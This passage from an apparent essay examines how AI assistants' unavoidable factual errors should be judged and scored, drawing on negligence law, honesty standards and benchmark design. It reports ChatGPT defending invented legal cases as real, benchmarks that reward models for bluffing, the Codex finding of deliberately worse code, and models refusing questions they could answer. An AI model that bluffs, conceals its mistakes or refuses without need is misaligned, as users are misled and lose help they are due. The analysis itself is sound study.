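One advantage of repetition is that it makes the error easier to find and correct. No single adviser would notice that 1,000 clients of different firms had filed late, but a provider could notice thousands of complaints about one country and correct the answer for everyone. The model may therefore be unable to avoid the error in any of those conversations, while the provider could prevent it after the first few. The provider can no longer claim inability at a point when separate human advisers who had made the same number of errors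 still could.

Human novices also improve through the work. Society accepts learner drivers partly because they will become competent, and a lawyer who studies for an unfamiliar case is better prepared for the next. A model in ordinary use does not usually improve like this. It can look up a date in one conversation and may store notes about a user, but a correction from one user does not normally carry over to conversations with others. To become better qualified, it depends on the provider to retrain it or connect it to better sources. Any duty to keep up to date, such as doctors and lawyers have, must therefore fall on the provider.

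Providers can also change the role itself. Earp and colleagues describe how an update stopped Replika, a companion chatbot, from responding to users' sexual advances, which distressed many users. They compare the provider to parents who hire a nanny and set the terms of her work. But a nanny may come to care about the child and act on that care, and parents normally want the child to be well even if they have to let the nanny go. An AI provider has no such built-in concern for the user. If it decided that shorter answers were cheaper and trained the model to leave out its doubts, the assistant would have no professional conscience or licensing body to help it resist.

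### Whether to narrow the role

Someone who is not qualified to practise medicine can give first aid and call a doctor rather than practise it badly, and nobody criticises a first-aider for failing to diagnose a rare disease. One could limit assistants' role in the same way, to what they can do well. An assistant whose job was to find the tax authority's page and report the date on it would seldom have a duty it could not meet.

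The law of negligence gives this idea some support. Gleeson cites an old principle that if an activity needs skill to be safe, undertaking it without that skill may itself be negligent. On that principle, a provider that knows its model is poor at tax dates should not let it answer questions about them, whether or not the model has duties of its own. A narrower role would also help users decide what to rely on. For example, a chatbot could tell users plainly that it has no expertise in tax and decline to answer tax questions.

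But the learner driver's case counts against letting ability set the standard. Being a beginner did not reduce Weston's duty. If it had, the worst drivers would have owed the least. If an assistant's role covers only the questions it can answer, a model that knows less has a smaller role and never fails in it. Providers would then have little reason to improve their models, and the woman who got the wrong date would have no complaint, because her question would fall outside the assistant's role.

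Drawing the line where a model's competence ends is also hard. The line may fall roughly between widely published deadlines and obscure ones, but a taxpayer cannot tell which kind hers is. Users understand boundaries around whole subjects, such as tax or medicine, but excluding a whole subject removes many correct answers along with the wrong ones.

The comparison with unqualified practitioners also assumes that a qualified one is available. Asscher and Musolesi note that people use AI to translate texts for which they would never have hired a translator. Similarly, many people who ask an assistant about tax would otherwise have guessed or asked a neighbour rather than consulted an accountant. For them, an assistant that is right most of the time and admits its doubts may be a clear improvement, and a rule designed to protect patients from quacks would leave them worse off. The case for exclusion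 is stronger where a mistake could be fatal or a confident answer might stop someone from seeing a doctor.

The objections are mostly to narrowing an assistant's role in words without changing what it does. Someone who operates on people is held to the same standard even if a sign on his door says he is not a surgeon. Similarly, if a provider says its assistant does not give tax advice but lets it answer every tax question, the assistant still gives tax advice. If it instead passes those questions on to the tax office, its role is narrower and users can see that it is.

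A provider can reasonably choose which tasks its assistant takes on, but it should not also get to choose how well the assistant has to do them. Once the provider lets the assistant answer questions about filing dates, it is fair to judge the assistant against what a competent one would do with the sources available. A competent assistant would check the official page and tell the user if it was two years old. It might still give the wrong date, but the user would know to call.

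## How evaluations should count errors that could not be avoided

Even a competent assistant that checks the official page will sometimes give the wrong filing date, and testers have to decide how to count that answer. Counting every error penalises assistants for things they had no way of knowing. Excusing unavoidable errors, which may seem fairer, would require testers to find out which errors those were. It would also give a provider whose product did badly a reason to say that most of its errors were unavoidable.

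### Which errors existing standards excuse

In an ordinary test of accuracy, a grader compares the assistant's answers with the correct ones and counts every error, whether or not the assistant could have avoided it.

Evans and colleagues would count only negligent falsehoods. They would treat a false statement as negligent if AI systems of the time could generally have recognised, from the information the system had, that the statement was likely to be false. They do not consider how capable the particular system was, because a company could otherwise escape the standard by deploying a weak system, or one that only seemed weak. Similarly, a learner driver's inexperience does not lower the standard she has to meet.

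One way to apply this test is to put other systems in the same situation. Evans and colleagues imagine an AI system that sells hats and claims they block almost all ultraviolet light, though they block only one kind, UVB. The claim is negligent if almost all other sales systems would have said something much more truthful or admitted that they did not know. But this method needs rival systems, and those also trained to sell hats may exaggerate in the same way. Evaluators could instead train a panel of AI systems to estimate how accurate a statement is. A statement would then count as negligent if both the evaluators and the panel rated it below a set threshold. With either method, the standard rises as AI improves, because evaluators would keep updating the systems they use for comparison.

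*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, judges a model by what that particular model could have done. It counts a model as misaligned if the model doesn't give the output the user would prefer, even though it is able to give that output and to tell that the user wants it. A latent ability also counts, such as one that appears only after someone rewords the prompt or trains the model on a little more data, as long as the model already had the ability.

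The researchers applied this criterion to an experiment with 158 programming problems. Before each problem, they showed Codex three solutions to other problems, either all correct or all subtly wrong. Codex wrote worse code after the wrong solutions, and the gap was larger for larger models. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little. Since Codex did better after correct solutions, the researchers concluded that it was able to write better code and was therefore misaligned. They considered the objection that the wrong solutions might have left it unable to write good code, but thought this was unlikely to explain much of the gap because Codex's training data already contained plenty of bad code.

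By the Codex criterion, a model that never learned the filing date is not misaligned just because it gets the date wrong. But it probably is misaligned if it states a guess it is 60% sure of as fact, when a different prompt would have made it mention its doubt. The criterion uses "can" broadly, since it includes what a model could do after retraining, and an assistant cannot retrain itself during a conversation. An error that counts as misalignment may therefore reflect the provider's work more than anything the assistant could have done at the time.

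*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes dishonesty, where a system states something it "believes" to be false, from incompetence, where it states a falsehood that it assesses as true. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) likewise counts a statement as dishonest only if it contradicts the model's own beliefs and is meant to make people accept it. Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's internal workings what it assesses as true. When they can't, Song and colleagues say, there is no practical way to apply the concept of honesty.

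The distinction between "dishonest" and "incompetent" answers leaves out a common kind of error. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, it probably did not assess any of them as true, and it may not have assessed them as false either. "Negligent" describes such answers better than either term.

Suppose returns are due on 31 March, but an assistant says without qualification that they are due on 30 April. It fails a test of accuracy whatever the reason. The other standards would probably judge it as follows:

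| Why the assistant said 30 April | Evans and colleagues | *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every source it could reach gave that date | Not negligent | Not misaligned | Incompetent |
| It was guessing, and could have said so | Negligent | Misaligned | Unclear |
| It is a weak model that confidently gets wrong what its rivals get right | Negligent | Not misaligned | Incompetent |
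| Its internal workings favoured 31 March, as its rivals' would have | Negligent | Misaligned | Dishonest |

The disagreement about the weak model reflects different purposes. A developer who wants to repair it needs to know that it lacks knowledge, because training it to be more candid would not help. A regulator who excused it for lacking knowledge would reward the company for selling a weak model. The negligence standard compares a model with other systems, so it would instead excuse a model far ahead of its rivals for stating falsehoods that only that model could recognise.

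### What companies ask of their own models

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, be calibrated and open about its confidence, and handle the limits of its expertise responsibly. It does not require Claude always to be right. It says Claude will make mistakes, some of them serious, and should take ownership of them without excessive anxiety or perfectionism. This implies that Claude should admit and correct even the mistakes nobody would blame it for.

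OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, pays more attention to outcomes. Its first version, from May 2024, ranked them from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

Versions from 2025 add a rule of thumb that the model should express uncertainty whenever this would, or should, affect what the user does.

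Under this ranking, inability does not excuse an error, since a wrong answer is worse than none however good the model's reasons for giving it. An assistant that is 60% sure of a date also can't decide from the ranking alone whether to give it. Giving the date with a warning has a 60% chance of the second-best outcome and a 40% chance of the fourth, while declining guarantees the third. The choice depends on how much better the second outcome is than the third, and the third than the fourth.

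### When a guess is worth making

Right-or-wrong grading makes guessing the best policy however unsure a model is. A model with a 1% chance of getting a date right scores 0.01 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but an admission of ignorance may score lower under its marking scheme than an answer rated fair that contains made-up facts. They argue that developers who optimise models for such tests are in effect training them to bluff, as exams encourage students to do. They think adding a few hallucination tests will not help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

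They propose that each question's instructions state how confident a model should be before it answers. If this threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, 75% means 3, and 90% means 9. (Their paper prints 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.)

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. Its expected score is

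p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

If p is the chance of being right and t is the threshold, answering beats abstaining when the expected score, p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), is greater than zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The assistant should therefore answer only if its chance of being right is above the threshold. With a threshold of 75%, an assistant that is 60% sure of the filing date has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain.

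The hypothetical assistant with 100 questions about deadlines gets 60 right and 40 wrong if it answers them all. If it abstains when in doubt, it gets 55 right and 10 wrong and leaves 35 unanswered. Its total score depends heavily on the threshold:

| | Answers everything | Abstains when in doubt | Says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only right answers count | 60 | 55 | 0 |
| Threshold 50%, penalty 1 | 20 | 45 | 0 |
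| Threshold 75%, penalty 3 | −60 | 25 | 0 |
| Threshold 90%, penalty 9 | −300 | −35 | 0 |

The assistant does best by answering everything only if the threshold is below about 14%, because just 5 of its 35 doubtful answers are right. If the threshold is above about 85%, it does best by not answering at all, because that is the share of its other 65 answers that are right.

The rule still penalizes each unavoidable error. With a threshold of 75%, the assistant that abstains when in doubt loses 30 points for 10 wrong dates that it could not distinguish from the right ones. But the group of answers that included those dates gained 55 points overall, so giving them was still a good policy. Similarly, someone who takes a bet at good odds and loses still has to pay, and she can't call this unfair if she knew the odds.

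This is partly why Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold. Students would reasonably object to an exam that took off an undisclosed number of points for each mistake. With a stated threshold, a single model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers. Otherwise, a model that answers readily will do better on some tests, and one that abstains more often will do better on others.

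The rule works well only if a model's confidence is a reasonable guide to its accuracy. An overconfident model such as GPT-6 Luna would often answer when it should abstain. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that not every answer is simply right, wrong or "I don't know". If graders mark only the date, an assistant that wrongly says "30 April, but please check" loses as many points as one that states the same date as fact, although the user is much better off with the warning.

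Testers also have to choose the threshold. Ideally the penalty would match the harm an error does, but the same wrong date may lead to a fine for one user and do no harm to another. Kalai and colleagues therefore think somewhat arbitrary thresholds are acceptable as long as testers state them.

AA-Omniscience, the factual test run by Artificial Analysis, in effect uses a confidence threshold of 50%, because a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains. Claude Fable 5.1's leading score of 46 came from about 68 right and 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the same answers would have scored 2, and with a penalty of 9, −130. The more cautious Gemini 4 Argon would have overtaken Fable at a penalty of 3 if it got more than about one question in eight right.

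Which of these models is better therefore depends on how harmful one thinks wrong answers are. But rescoring old answers may be unfair to Fable, which might have abstained more often if the instructions had included a higher penalty.

### Testing models on questions they should not be able to answer

Another way to deal with inability is to test models only on questions they are not expected to be able to answer, and see what they do. Ali Şenol, Russell Bernard and Huan Liu took this approach in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, using answers they collected in August 2026. They compiled 3,000 questions, with equal numbers about:

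- people, places, works and other things that do not exist
- events that took place after the models' training data ended
- true but very obscure facts
- details that the researchers had blacked out of a document supplied with the question

The researchers switched off search and excluded any answer for which the provider reported that the model had reasoned first. They then gave each of 14 models an "epistemic honesty" score. The score was based 30% on how often the model abstained or hedged, 45% on how often it avoided stating a falsehood without qualification, and 25% on how well its stated confidence matched its accuracy when it gave an unqualified answer.

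The scores ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet. Models that abstained or hedged more often were not always better calibrated. Claude 4.5 Haiku did so most often, on 86% of questions, but its calibration score was only 0.58. GPT-5.4-mini did so on just 28% of questions but had the second-highest calibration score, 0.63.

To check whether the low scorers were simply less capable, the researchers restored the blacked-out details in 259 documents and asked the models to find them. Together the models answered 99.2% of the questions correctly, and none made more than five errors. GPT-5.4-mini made no errors but ranked twelfth on honesty, with a score of 0.41.

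The researchers stress that this test was meant to be easy. It shows that low scorers could read a detail off a page. A harder test of knowledge or reasoning might well have separated the models, and its results might have matched the honesty scores. So the study does not show that honesty is independent of capability in general.

The restored documents also served as a control. They showed that the models, which held back in 96.6% of cases when the detail was missing, were evidently not just refusing every question about a document. The other kinds of question had no such control. A model that declines to describe an invented institute may be detecting that it has no information about it, or it may decline to describe many real institutes too. A model that refused every question would get full marks on the first two parts of the score, though its overall score would be undefined because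 it would have no answers to calibrate.

The weights also rest on the assumption that models cannot answer the questions. An abstention earns credit under the first two parts, worth 0.75 in total, while an unqualified right answer earns only the 0.45 from the second. Unless calibration made up the difference, a model that was sure of an obscure fact would score higher by withholding it. This does not matter for questions about invented people, which have no right answer. But the models answered about 24% of the obscure questions correctly and without hedging, so some of them lost points for answering correctly. The researchers describe the weights as their own judgement about harms and recommend choosing different ones for uses such as medicine and law.

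The exact scores are less reliable than the broad ranking. A program sorted the answers into abstentions, hedges, correct assertions, and wrong assertions. Two people independently sorted a sample of 560 and agreed closely with each other, but less well with the program. It had understated the models' restraint by about 14 percentage points, and its errors differed between model families. Scores based on the human labels still put the same four Claude models at the top, but in a different order. The study did not cover the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon.

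### Reasons for and against excusing unavoidable errors

A score that leaves out unavoidable errors is of little use to a woman who relies on an AI assistant for her tax return. If an error leads to a fine, she pays the same amount whether or not the assistant could have avoided the error. An assistant with outdated sources could also score as well as one with current sources, so she couldn't tell from the scores which to use.

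Excusing unavoidable errors also weakens the incentive to fix them. A provider may be able to prevent errors that its assistant cannot avoid during a conversation. DeepSeek-V3 could not count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but the same company's R1 could. A test that excused V3 would have hidden this difference. If a developer or owner should reasonably have given a system some information but didn't, Evans and colleagues would plausibly hold that party responsible for a resulting falsehood as if the system had stated it "knowingly".

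It is also hard to prove that an error was unavoidable, whereas counting wrong answers requires only knowing the right ones. Testers can show that a model has an ability by finding a prompt that brings it out, but failing to find one doesn't show that the ability is missing. The Codex paper's criterion reflects this by listing conditions that are enough to show misalignment but none that would rule it out.

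The main reason to excuse unavoidable errors is fairness, but it is not obvious who is treated unfairly when they are counted. If Butlin and Viebahn are right that losing credibility is not bad for current models, giving them a low score does not wrong them. It could be unfair to a provider whose product had bad luck in which answers turned out to be false, but luck mostly evens out in a test with thousands of questions. A question that no assistant can answer also gives none of them an advantage, except that those that abstain will do better than those that guess, as they should.

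Fairness matters more when one error can lead to a sanction. If a regulator fines a company for a single false statement, luck has no chance to average out, so the company should be able to show that nobody could have known better. The negligence standard seems better suited to such cases than to ranking models. Evans and colleagues also want sanctions to rise sharply with the severity of a falsehood, so that a slight inaccuracy would bring a much smaller penalty than a claim that any well-informed person would recognise as far from the truth.

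A second reason for leniency is that developers use scores to train models. If they penalise a model for repeating a wrong date from an official page, it may learn to rely less on official pages, although these are usually the best source. No penalty can teach it to avoid only the errors it cannot distinguish from right answers, and a penalty of 9 would teach the hypothetical assistant to refuse every question about deadlines.

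Models might also respond by hedging everything. Evans and colleagues compare this to the long terms of service that nearly all customers ignore. They expect users would find constant caveats irritating and prefer assistants that use fewer, which would give developers a reason to limit them. That may well happen when people choose a chatbot for everyday use, but a company worried about being sued might still prefer too many warnings.

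If testers calculate an error rate by dividing the number of falsehoods by the number of claims, they may reward a model for adding obvious truths. An answer that gave the wrong filing date along with nine well-known facts about tax would be 90% accurate, but someone who relied on it could still file late.

It seems better to count every error when comparing assistants, and to report refusals separately. Testers can allow for unavoidable errors when they interpret the results, for example by comparing an assistant's error rate with the lowest that any current assistant achieves at the same refusal rate. If the two match, the assistant's errors may be unavoidable for now, but users can still see how many there are.

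### Three verdicts instead of one

Even a well-designed score does not distinguish an honest mistake from a reckless guess. An evaluation could instead report separately whether an answer was accurate, whether the assistant handled the limits of its knowledge well, and who, if anyone, is to blame for a mistake. These correspond roughly to Bradley's three uses of "ought", which are to express an ideal, to guide a choice and to assign blame.

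The verdicts can differ in the deadline case:

| What the assistant did | Accurate? | Handled its limits well? | Who is to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a wrong date from an official page that looked current, and named the page | No | Yes | Perhaps the tax authority |
| Stated a 60% guess as fact, and was right | Yes | No | Nobody was harmed, but the provider should correct the habit |
| Had no search tool, and gave a wrong date with a clear warning | No | Yes | The provider, if it left out the tool merely to save money |
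| Refused to give a date that it reliably gets right | No | No | The provider, if its training made the assistant too cautious |
| Confidently repeated an old date months after users had complained | No | Perhaps as well as it could | The provider |

A test that counted only right answers would rank the lucky guess above the careful use of an official page, but one that scored only honesty would not record that the user whose answer came from the official page still got the wrong date.

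Judging how well an assistant handled its limits is usually harder than judging its accuracy, because testers need to know what those limits were. They could ask the same question several times to see whether the date changes, or supply the missing information and check whether the assistant then answers, as the honesty study did with its blacked-out documents. These tests don't prove what the assistant could have done on a particular occasion, but over a batch of questions testers can measure how many errors it flagged and how many right answers it withheld. Those measurements are good evidence of how it handles its limits, even if nobody can explain each remaining error.

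Testers can also examine what an assistant does after a mistake, since it may be able to avoid defending an error that it could not have avoided making. Evans and colleagues doubt that any system could avoid falsehoods on every possible input, but they suggest that a system might always meet the weaker requirement of never lying to conceal an earlier mistake. Testers would ask follow-up questions or present contrary evidence, and check that the system gave its best answers and changed its position. ChatGPT failed in this way in *Mata v. Avianca*, when it told the lawyers that the cases it had invented were real.

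Evaluators who know whether an assistant's date is correct may judge its caution too harshly when the date is wrong and overlook a reckless guess when it is right. They could reduce this bias by judging how the assistant handled its limits before they see the correct answer.

A benchmark cannot establish who is to blame for errors, because that depends on what the provider had tested, what it knew about the errors, whether it could have prevented them and what it told users. Testers seldom have this information, so a leaderboard should report only accuracy and how well each assistant handles its limits. Blame should be decided in an investigation of a particular failure, where someone can examine the provider's records. Even if the investigation finds that nobody was to blame, the provider may still have to pay a fine, since the law can make it liable without fault.

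Separate verdicts would also let a company advertise only the more favorable one, such as the honesty of an inaccurate assistant or the accuracy of a reckless one. Publishing both figures together would make this harder. Buyers who want a single number could still combine them with the threshold rule, as long as the penalty for an error is stated next to the score.

The most useful result for the woman with the tax return might be that an assistant declines to answer about a third of questions about deadlines and gets 15% of the rest wrong. If she faced a large fine, she would have good reason to call the tax office even after a confident answer. Someone who only wanted a rough idea of when to start collecting receipts could reasonably rely on the assistant.
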